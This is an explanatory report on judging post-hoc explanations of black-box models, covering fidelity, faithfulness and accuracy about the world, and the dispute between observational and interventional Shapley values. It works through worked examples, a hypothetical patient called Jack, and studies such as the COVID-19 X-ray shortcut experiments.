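# What makes an explanation of a black-box AI system successful: fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

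## What does a black-box explanation claim, and what can it get wrong?

Explainable artificial intelligence, also called interpretable machine learning, is a branch of computer science concerned with making the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a patient's test results, and returns an output f(x), such as a diagnosis or a probability. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces f by searching a large family of functions for one whose outputs differ as little as possible from the known answers in a set of past cases. It selects that function whether or not a person could understand how it works.

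A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a small model can be hard to follow. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades. It had only two hidden layers of 20 artificial neurons each, yet it had 941 adjustable weights, and the leading networks of the time had more than ten million. A firm may also withhold a simple model to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. In both situations, outsiders have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model produced after training by a method separate from the model's own computation.

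### Jack's diagnosis

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, imagines that a high-performing model f, trained on extensive biomedical data, diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms and does not fit the usual profile. Both he and his general practitioner, Dr Jill, are puzzled, and the treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous. When they ask why f made this diagnosis, the company that licenses the software tells them to accept it because f is very accurate.

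The reply may well be true, and it gives Jack some reason to believe the diagnosis. It is a statement about f's record over many patients, though, and he asked why. His "why" could mean at least three things:

- What would f output for other inputs, for instance for a patient just like Jack with a slower heart?
- What did f rely on when it produced this output for Jack?
- What in Jack's body accounts for the disease?

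Watson distinguishes the model from what he calls the system, which here is Jack as a biological organism. Causal questions about the model are comparatively easy to answer. If f is fixed, deterministic and open to queries, Dr Jill can change each input and observe the output, which she cannot do with Jack. But her findings about f may not apply to him. For example, heart rate might be a reliable proxy for an unmeasured mechanism that drives the disease. Lowering it in the record would then flip f's output, but lowering Jack's actual heart rate would not cure him. The altered record might even describe a patient who could not exist, and f would still return an output. These problems can arise even when f's predictions are perfect.

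An explanation can also match what f outputs but be wrong about what f relies on. Suppose a fast heart rate and low potassium always occur together in the patient records, and f uses only the heart rate. Someone who believes that f uses potassium will predict every output on those records correctly but still be wrong about f. The textbook chapter *Properties of Explanations* describes how two models can make similar predictions from different features, which is usually called the *Rashomon effect*.

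### How the common methods explain an output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model g to f around one input. The program makes thousands of altered copies z of Jack's record, runs f on each, and picks the linear model g that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where the weight π shrinks as a copy becomes less like Jack, and a cap on the number of features keeps g short. (Strictly, g works on a simplified description of z that records which features the program kept and which it removed.) Jack would get a brief list with signed weights: fast heart rate for the disease, normal temperature against it.

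Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. SHAP starts from f's average output, adds Jack's features one at a time, and measures how far each one moves the expected output. A feature's contribution is its average shift over all the orders in which the features can be added. The starting value plus all the contributions equals f's output for Jack exactly. If f's average output is a probability of 0.02 and its output for Jack is 0.91, the contributions might be +0.52 for heart rate, +0.30 for white cell count, +0.11 for age and −0.04 for blood pressure. Researchers compute the expected output in two ways, which can give different contributions for Jack. LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which are numbers for each feature's contribution to the output.

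For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel and shades the pixel by the derivative's size. If f took a chest scan as input, Jack would see a heat map of his scan, brightest where a small change would move the disease score most. The map leaves out the derivative's sign, so a bright patch may count for or against the disease.

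A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. To find one, Wachter and colleagues measure the change in each feature relative to how much that feature typically varies, which favours explanations that alter only one or two features. For one woman in a database of diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage, their method calculated the serum insulin level that would have given her a risk score of about 0.5. Jack's counterfactual explanation might be that f would not have returned this diagnosis if his resting heart rate had been 64 instead of 96. This statement is only about f, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements "need not reflect reality".

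Finally, a rationale is a part of the input that an explanation identifies as having mattered. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a system in which one network selects a few phrases from a text and another predicts from those phrases alone. Training favours selections that are short but sufficient for the prediction. The two networks learn together, so this rationale is part of the model and not post hoc, but *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) presents a method that extracts rationales post hoc. If f took Dr Jill's notes as input, Jack might see the words "pulse 96 at rest" highlighted.

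These explanations differ greatly in how much they imply about the model's outputs. Dr Jill can check the counterfactual with one query, by entering 64 and seeing what the model returns. LIME's surrogate implies an output for every patient near Jack, and a great many queries could test it. A heat map implies no output until someone adds a rule for reading it, such as that blanking out the bright pixels should change the diagnosis. These differences cause much of the difficulty in judging explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing criteria can give opposite results for the same explanation, partly because they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation claims.

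### The standards

**Fidelity** is how closely an explanation's predictions agree with the model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. For a surrogate g of a model f that gives yes-or-no diagnoses, it is the share of inputs in the set for which g(x) = f(x). Fidelity therefore depends on which inputs are in the set. If f diagnoses Jack's disease in one patient out of a thousand, a surrogate that never diagnoses it agrees with f on 99.9 per cent of patients but disagrees with f about Jack. Ribeiro and colleagues say that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this is true only when global agreement is perfect. When an explanation yields no predictions of its own, researchers can measure fidelity by showing people the input and the explanation and asking them what the model will output.

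**Faithfulness** is whether an explanation correctly represents what the model relied on to produce an output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They found no standard answer to what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them, only a variety of tests that rest on unstated assumptions. This has changed little since. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe the process directly, so researchers use proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

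**Accuracy about the world** is whether what an explanation says is true of the thing the model makes predictions about, here Jack's body. It is easy to confuse with the **reliability of the model**, which is how well f's predictions match real outcomes. The software company vouched only for reliability. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adds that a scientist who has established that a model is reliable and that an explanation of it is faithful still does not know whether the model reaches its outcomes in the way the phenomenon does.

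*Properties of Explanations* uses "accuracy" in yet another sense, to mean how well an explanation predicts unseen data when somebody uses it as a predictor. Fidelity and reliability together set a lower limit on this accuracy. If f is right about 95 per cent of patients and a surrogate agrees with f on 90 per cent of them, the surrogate is right about at least 85 per cent. But even a surrogate that was right about every patient could give Jack a false idea of what made him ill.

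**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge assumes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. They also warn against using human judgement to test faithfulness, and this warning bears on many results. Lei and colleagues, for example, report that about 96 per cent of the words their system selected to explain ratings of a beer's appearance fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. This figure measures agreement with people, and it would be just as high for a model that reached its ratings in some other way, provided the selected words looked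 right.

An implausible explanation is also hard to interpret. If the explanation of Jack's diagnosis named the ward where a nurse took his blood, Dr Jill could not tell whether f relied on the ward or the explanation method had misreported f. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Unifying VXAI* that a viewer who dislikes a heat map does not know whether the model or the map is wrong.

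### Two words that authors swap

Few authors distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues name "local fidelity" as an essential criterion, explain it as being "locally faithful", and measure it by how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. Lundberg and Lee use "local accuracy" to mean that a surrogate matches the model at the input being explained. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, criticize papers for using the same term for different quantities, but treat "Faithfulness / Fidelity" as a single property. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) requires explanations to be faithful to the model and then calls this aim fidelity.

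Other definitions conflict. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as "how well an explanation approximates the black-box model's predictions", but lists faithfulness correlation as one of the metrics for it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with "the underlying mechanisms the model used to predict an outcome", and treats faithfulness and truthfulness as synonyms for it. Dembinsky and colleagues, who reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, reverse the definitions above. Their "Fidelity" requires an explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning, and their "Output Faithfulness" is a surrogate's agreement with the black box.

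Papers define faithfulness differently, and the same explanation can meet one definition and fail another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful when it makes an observer better at predicting the model's output on related inputs. The glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) requires that it accurately represent "what the original model actually computes". If the related inputs come from the hospital's records, the belief that f uses potassium easily passes the predictive test, but it is false about what f computes. A reported "faithfulness" score therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers compared anything besides outputs. From here on, this report uses fidelity to refer to outputs and faithfulness to refer to what the model relied on, whichever word a paper uses.

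Jack's case can show how far the standards differ. Suppose the diagnosis is correct, and a hormone imbalance that no test in his record measures causes the disease and speeds up his heart. The model f relied mainly on his heart rate and does not use potassium, although a fast heart rate and low potassium nearly always occur together in the hospital's records.

| Explanation Jack might get | Passes | Fails |
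|---|---|---|
| A surrogate model with potassium in the place of heart rate | Fidelity: it matches f on nearly every record | Faithfulness: f does not use potassium |
| "It's because of your fast heart rate" | Faithfulness: f relied mainly on heart rate | Accuracy about the world: the fast heart rate is an effect of the imbalance |
| "It's because of a hormone imbalance" | Accuracy about the world: the imbalance causes the disease | Faithfulness: f had no hormone data |
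| "You caught it on your trip abroad" | Plausibility: Dr Jill finds it convincing | Accuracy about the world: the disease is not infectious |

The model is right about Jack in every row, so its reliability cannot help him choose among the four explanations. The heart-rate explanation is probably the most worrying, because it is true of f, but Jack wants to know what is wrong with him and will take it as a claim about his body.

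## Should an explanation be true to the model or true to the data?

The heart-rate explanation was true of f but would mislead Jack about his body. Watson thinks many authors run into this problem without noticing. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be faithful, but few authors say whether to the model or to the process that generated the data, here Jack's biology. Watson calls this *ambiguous fidelity*, a term that covers both faithfulness and accuracy about the world.

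Watson treats the model f and the system, Jack's body, as two *levels of abstraction* at which one can interpret Jack's question. Causes are much easier to find in the model than in Jack's body.

Watson lists three old obstacles to finding causes in the world. A regularity that has held so far may not continue. A hidden third factor, or confounder, may cause a correlation. And nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so any claim about what the treatment did for that patient involves some guesswork. None of these obstacles arises when Dr Jill queries a fixed, deterministic f. She can run it with a heart rate of 96 and again with 64. She will get the same two outputs tomorrow, and nothing outside the record can affect them.

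She has difficulty deciding which altered records are worth running. Researchers disagree about this, most clearly over Shapley values.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

SHAP needs f's expected output when one knows only some of Jack's features. But f cannot run on half a record, so something has to fill the gaps. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the Shapley value of feature i as

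$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(S^R\cup\{i\})-v(S^R)\bigr]$$

where M is the number of features, R runs over all the orders in which one can add them, and S^R is the set of features that come before i in the order R. The *value function* v(S) is the expected output when one knows only the features in S. There are two main candidates for it:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=E[f(x)\mid do(S)]$$

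The observational value function averages f over patients who share Jack's known values. If we know only that his heart rate is 96, the missing potassium level comes from other patients with a heart rate of 96, and it will usually be low. The interventional value function keeps Jack's known values and fills in the rest from all patients. The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable to a value rather than observing it. Many papers call the observational version "conditional" or "on-manifold" and the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold". Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

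A two-feature model can show the difference. Let f(x) = x₁, so f ignores x₂. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The output to explain is f(1, 1) = 1.

| What one knows | Interventional expected output | Observational expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8, so the average output is 0.8 too. If x₁ comes from the whole population instead, the average output is 0. With two features there are two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two steps:

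- **Interventional:** φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1 and φ₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.
- **Observational:** φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½[(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4.

Both pairs add up to f's output, as Shapley values should, but the observational version gives 40 per cent of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. It would likewise give Jack's potassium some of the credit for a diagnosis that f based on his heart rate.

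Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives a general formula for linear models with two correlated features. For x = (0, 1), it gives observational values of −0.4 for x₁ and +0.4 for x₂, even though x₁ and the output of f are both exactly average. These values are baffling as a description of what f did with x₁, but reasonable as a record of someone's expectations, because learning x₂ raised the expected output to 0.8 and learning x₁ then brought it back to 0.

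### Unused features and impossible patients

The *Dummy axiom* requires that feature i get no credit (φᵢ = 0) if changing it never changes f's output, whatever the values of the other features. Chen and colleagues attribute the axiom to Sundararajan and Najmi. Interventional values satisfy it, but observational values do not.

This is confusing because Shapley values are well known for satisfying an axiom of the same name. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain that the original axiom concerns the value function v, not the model f. In the example, learning x₂ moves the observational v from 0 to 0.8, so x₂ is not a dummy in the game-theoretic sense. But someone who wants to know what a model relies on cares about f.

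The interventional version has a different problem because it runs the model on inputs that could not exist. Watson borrows an example from Hooker and Mentch, in which a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy. A common way to measure the importance of pregnancy is to shuffle that column of the data and see how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model will probably do badly on them, and pregnancy will look important even if it has no bearing on the outcome. Interventional Shapley values mix records in a similar way. To explain a prediction about a pregnant woman, the program at one point keeps only her pregnancy status and draws the sex from the whole population, so about half of the resulting records describe pregnant men.

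*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues for observational values for this reason. A policy chooses an action in each state of an environment, and according to the paper, its behaviour in a state that cannot occur has no clear interpretation. How much impossible inputs matter depends on the model. They do no harm in the worked example because the function f(x) = x₁ behaves sensibly everywhere, but a neural network's output for an impossible input, such as a pregnant man, is more or less an accident of training.

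### Three demonstrations

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They recommend interventional values for being "true to the model" and observational values for being "true to the data". They support this with three demonstrations, all using linear or logistic models.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people in the United States to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so interventional values gave it no credit. When the researchers included BMI in the observational calculation, it received credit and the other features received less. The observational values of the model's four inputs therefore depended on whether the researchers added a fifth feature that the model did not use. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could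 help detect when a lender has removed a sensitive feature but the model can still exploit its correlates.

For the true-to-the-model case, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each version of the Shapley values, then set up to ten of those features to the population average, one at a time, and recorded the model's predicted odds of default. Following the interventional ranking lowered the odds much more than following the other ranking. This is to be expected, because in a linear model with coefficients β and feature means μ, the interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature i moves to its mean. The test therefore shows what interventional values are good for but does not provide independent evidence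 for them. It also measures only the model's predictions. A real applicant who changed one feature might change others too, and might be no more likely to repay.

The demonstration about the data is more of a test, because either version of Shapley values could have performed better. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a kind of linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked all 1,000 genes by their average Shapley values. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes at every point in the list. Observational Shapley values share credit among correlated genes, so a causal gene that the Lasso had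 dropped could still rank highly.

A simpler solution was to replace the Lasso with Elastic Net, another form of linear regression, which spreads its weights over correlated genes during training. Interventional values for an Elastic Net model recovered the causal genes about as well as observational values for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. If the aim is to learn about the world, changing the model may be better than changing the explanation.

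### The case for a single right answer

Janzing and colleagues reject this division of labour and hold that interventional values are simply correct. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Heart rate and potassium may affect each other or share a cause in Jack's body, but they are separate fields in his record, so overwriting one doesn't change the other. They argue that the only causal fact needed to work out what an entry contributes is that the entries cause the output, and that this leads directly to the interventional value function. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the observational value function and used the interventional one as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was the correct value function and that attempts to "improve" it made SHAP worse.

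Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, take the opposite view. They describe the interventional approach as "garbage-in-garbage-out" because it depends on how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. They also show how the approach could hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the new network's interventional value for sex was zero. The observational values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that observational values measure a model's dependence on the information in a feature, whether or not the model uses that feature directly.

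Both groups also offer experiments with a known correct answer, but each chose an answer that favors its own side. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), where αⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, as that feature's true contribution. This expression is the interventional value of a linear model, so interventional values were almost certain to come closer to it, as they did over 1,000 runs on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data.

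Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. For 99 per cent of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, 0 or 1. For the rest, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features received the five largest values. Interventional values failed this test about a quarter of the time with little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise, while observational values failed far less often. Combining half of a 0-point with half of a 1-point creates a new outlier, so the interventional calculation includes many artificial outliers. This clearly shows the harm that impossible inputs can do. But the "correct" answer describes how the researchers made the outliers, and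 a detector could have identified them in some other way.

The census experiment is the stronger argument, but observational values cannot always show which features a model uses. They are the same for any two models that agree on all the data, which Frye and colleagues count as an advantage. If a fast heart rate and low potassium always occurred together, observational values could not distinguish a model that uses heart rate from one that uses potassium, as a faithful explanation must. An observational value for sex is also hard to interpret in an audit. It could mean that the model reconstructs sex from other features, or only that the model uses something correlated with sex, as x₁ is with x₂ in the worked example. The value therefore gives an auditor a reason to investigate but does not establish discrimination.

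### Does the dispute dissolve?

Watson says the debate is "dissolved (rather than resolved)" once people specify what they are asking. Someone who suspects that f misdiagnosed Jack because of his race should use interventional values, which show how f uses race. Someone who trusts f and thinks it may have found an unknown marker of the disease should use observational values.

Recent work mostly agrees. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. For example, a function may not depend on the feature, the feature may carry no information about the outcome, it may add nothing to what the other features already provide, or intervening on it may have no effect. They treat these as separate scientific questions, not rival estimates of one quantity. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that asking which of two conflicting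 attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and they want researchers to report the value function they used.

Watson is right that the two camps are asking different questions, which explains how each could produce experiments in its own favour. But even when the question is clear, neither kind of Shapley value is guaranteed to answer it.

Dr Jill wants to know what is wrong with Jack. To find "the right causal structure" in such a case, Watson recommends observational values along with a causal model of the system. Most of the causal information would have to come from that model. Rozenfeld shows that, with two features, observational values are the average of the values obtained under two incompatible causal assumptions. In the worked example, if x₁ causes x₂ and one always adds the cause first, the values are 1 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, they are 0.2 and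 0.8. The average is 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the real direction of causation, and even if neither feature causes the other. Rozenfeld concludes that using observational values confuses correlation with causation and that nobody should use them with correlated features. This conclusion is too strong if one reads the values only as a summary of what the features reveal about the output, but it is a serious objection to reading them as causes.

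*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a third value function, in which "do" means intervening on the real feature rather than on its entry in the record. It requires knowing how the features cause one another. In the worked example, it gives 0.6 and 0.4 if x₂ causes x₁, because changing x₂ would then change x₁ and so the output. If x₁ causes x₂, or a hidden factor causes both, it gives 1 and 0. The data are identical in every case, so the data and the model alone cannot determine which answer applies.

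Heskes and colleagues also give an example in which interventional values leave out something people would want to know. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone, and two days are both 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. The interventional explanations for the two days are identical, although 13°C is mild for winter and the season partly determines the temperature.

Even a perfect model would not make observational values causal. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Under observational values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes because it offers another explanation for a high reading (breakfast is a suppressor variable here). That is sound as evidence, but it does not mean that large breakfasts prevent diabetes. The leukaemia experiment could not have revealed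 this kind of error, because Chen and colleagues generated the drug response from the genes, so no gene was an effect of the response.

Observational values can be unclear even when the question is not about causes. Suppose someone asks how informative x₂ is about the output. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output by 0.8 if x₁ is unknown, but does not change it if x₁ is already known. These are answers to two of the questions that Raskutti and colleagues separate, and the observational value of 0.4 is their average. Raskutti and colleagues warn that a method's scores may not identify the kind of relevance the method is meant to measure, and this seems to be an example.

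Questions about the model are easier, but interventional values answer only some of them. By the Dummy axiom, a non-zero value for heart rate shows that f uses heart rate somewhere, but it may show little else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. They prove that interventional SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. If Jack knows only that f is such a tree, he can learn no more about how f might diagnose other patients from the exact SHAP values for his record than from his own diagnosis. The values become informative if he also knows that the tree is shallow. Impossible inputs are also still a problem, though perhaps a fixable one. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*,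 proposes a form of interventional averaging that avoids evaluating the model in regions where it may not be well defined.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* suggests that the choice may ultimately depend on the people who use the explanations, provided they understand the assumptions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably improved their accuracy. Compared with no explanation, observational values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent, while interventional values raised them by 11 per cent, which could easily be chance. Analysts who chose the version that made them most confident would probably choose observational values and make no better decisions.

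## Does a faithful explanation of an accurate model tell us about the world?

Many scientists now train a model to predict something they do not understand, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a finding about the thing itself. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin cite examples from neuroscience, physics, economics and several other fields, and argue that this inference fails even when the model and the explanation are both perfect. If they are right, Dr Jill could not treat an explanation of f as a finding about Jack's disease, even if the dispute over Shapley values were settled, the explanation were perfectly faithful, and she had proof that f is always right.

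### Two links

The inference runs along a chain. The explanation g describes the model f, and f tracks the phenomenon:

$$\text{phenomenon}\;\leftarrow\; f\;\leftarrow\; g$$

Researchers check the link between the model f and the phenomenon when they measure f's reliability, and the link between the explanation g and f when they assess g's faithfulness. Reliability gives a scientist a reason to believe f's next prediction, and faithfulness gives her a true description of f. But she wants a reason to believe that the phenomenon has a certain causal structure or mechanism. Oh and Jin argue that the two checks together cannot give her this, because the first uses only the phenomenon's outcomes and the second uses only the model, so neither examines the phenomenon's structure.

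They accept the use of opaque models for prediction. A good track record can justify believing a prediction even when nobody knows why it is right. But they object to claims about mechanism, and they support this objection with three cases in which f agrees with the phenomenon more and more widely.

### X-rays from the wrong hospitals

The easiest failure to catch is a shortcut that stops working on data from another source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the design of several published systems. The X-rays of infected patients came from an online collection of 408 images, many of them figures in scientific papers, and those of uninfected patients came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between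 the two collections therefore coincided exactly with the diagnosis. The networks did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

Saliency maps showed part of the reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, and the style of these markers differed between the collections. To test whether the maps were right, the researchers swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these had a larger effect than the markers on the infected patient's image, and only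 four had a larger effect on the uninfected patient's.

The maps were therefore faithful, at least about the markers. But a marker and a patch of diseased lung can be equally bright on a saliency map. The researchers could tell the shortcut from the disease because they knew where the images had come from and what radiologists look for.

DeGrave and colleagues are more favourable to explanations, and conclude that hospitals should require them before using such models. This is compatible with Oh and Jin's argument. A faithful explanation can expose a bad model if its readers already know enough about the disease to recognise a wrong reason, but scientists hoping to discover an unknown mechanism may not know what a wrong reason would look like.

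### A shortcut that works everywhere

Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers because their style varied from place to place. Other shortcuts vary much less, such as how patients are positioned, which the X-ray networks also relied on. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in an uninfected patient's X-ray to the top corners of the image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. They found the same confound in the Spanish images, so some of the networks' remaining success there may also have been unrelated to the disease. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting COVID-19 itself.

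Oh and Jin consider the extreme case, in which posture corresponds to the diagnosis in every population anyone could test. A network that relies on posture and a network that relies on the lungs would then make the same predictions for every available patient. Testing another population would distinguish the networks only if posture and diagnosis did not correspond there, which the assumption rules out.

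A patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person could settle the matter. Since no such patient turns up, researchers could edit signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or look for a ward that positions every patient the same way. Both approaches require some knowledge of the disease, such as what it looks like in a lung.

A faithful explanation is still useful here because it would show which of the two networks we have, something no amount of testing on patients could do. But it would not show whether posture is part of the disease. We already know that it isn't, but if a network relied on an unfamiliar pattern of gene activity, nobody might know whether that pattern was part of the disease.

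### Two perfect predictors

Finally, even if f is right about every possible input and uses no shortcuts, it may still work differently from the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose someone builds a triangular stack of cans from rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. One program predicts the total by adding up the rows in turn, and another computes n(n + 1)/2. Both are always right. A faithful explanation of the second would include a multiplication and a halving, but building the stack involves neither.

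A scientist who had the row-adding program and a faithful explanation of it would believe something true about how the stack grows. Oh and Jin argue that she would not know it, because her belief would be true only by luck. With the other program, she would also have had a perfect record and a faithful explanation, but her belief would have been false.

This last step is too quick, because nearly all evidence can accompany a false belief. A positive result from a good medical test can justify a diagnosis even though the test is sometimes wrong. Similarly, if models that predict well usually shared the structure of what they predict, a perfect record would be fallible evidence about that structure. Oh and Jin think such models usually do not share it. They cite the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who holds that machine-learning models often rely on relationships quite unlike the real causes. The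 X-ray networks fit this view, but it is an empirical generalisation that may hold for some kinds of model more than others. The main conclusion holds either way, because any finding about which models tend to resemble their targets would be an additional premise, beyond the reliability of f and the faithfulness of g.

To ensure that a model resembles the disease, researchers could build known causes into it before training, for instance by allowing only models whose predictions depend on the state of the lungs. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model could describe the disease correctly. But the researchers would have supplied the part about the known causes themselves. The constraint would also fix only the model's main parts and their connections, so within each part the model could still differ from the disease, as the formula differs from the growing stack.

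### Features that have nothing to do with the outcome

The markers and the posture were at least correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. A model can also rely on a *suppressor variable*, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, a large breakfast can explain a high blood glucose reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may correct for age even though the disease is equally common at every age. If SHAP gives Jack's age a contribution of +0.11, f may only be adjusting his heart rate for his age.

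Haufe and colleagues say that people who use feature attributions to check models, make discoveries or choose treatments are assuming the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome Y:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here e_j is the importance of feature X_j, and the symbol on the right means "is not independent of". (With real data, the importance must also be statistically significant.)

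Their simplest counterexample is X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y and so contains no information about it. X₁ is a noisy version of Y. The best linear model is f = X₁ + X₂, which cancels the noise and recovers Y exactly. To calculate Shapley values, let Y and X₂ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and take a case in which Y = 1 and X₂ = 2. Then X₁ = −1, and f outputs 1. As before, only the observational version uses the known value when it fills in a missing feature.

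| What one knows | Interventional expected output | Observational expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| X₂ = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The −0.5 arises because Y and X₂ contribute equally to the variation in X₁, so on average half of any value of X₁ comes from Y. The Shapley values are again averages over the two orders:

- **Interventional:** φ₁ = ½[(−1 − 0) + (1 − 2)] = −1 and φ₂ = ½[(2 − 0) + (1 − (−1))] = 2.
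- **Observational:** φ₁ = ½[(−0.5 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 0.25 and φ₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − (−0.5))] = 0.75.

Both versions give more credit to X₂, which is unrelated to Y, than to X₁. The interventional values accurately describe f, which adds its two entries. The observational values are supposed to be true to the data, but they still give X₂ three times as much credit as X₁. All of X₂'s credit comes from the order in which it is added last, when learning its value reveals that X₁ was low only because of noise. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues do no better, giving 0 to X₁ and 1 to X₂.

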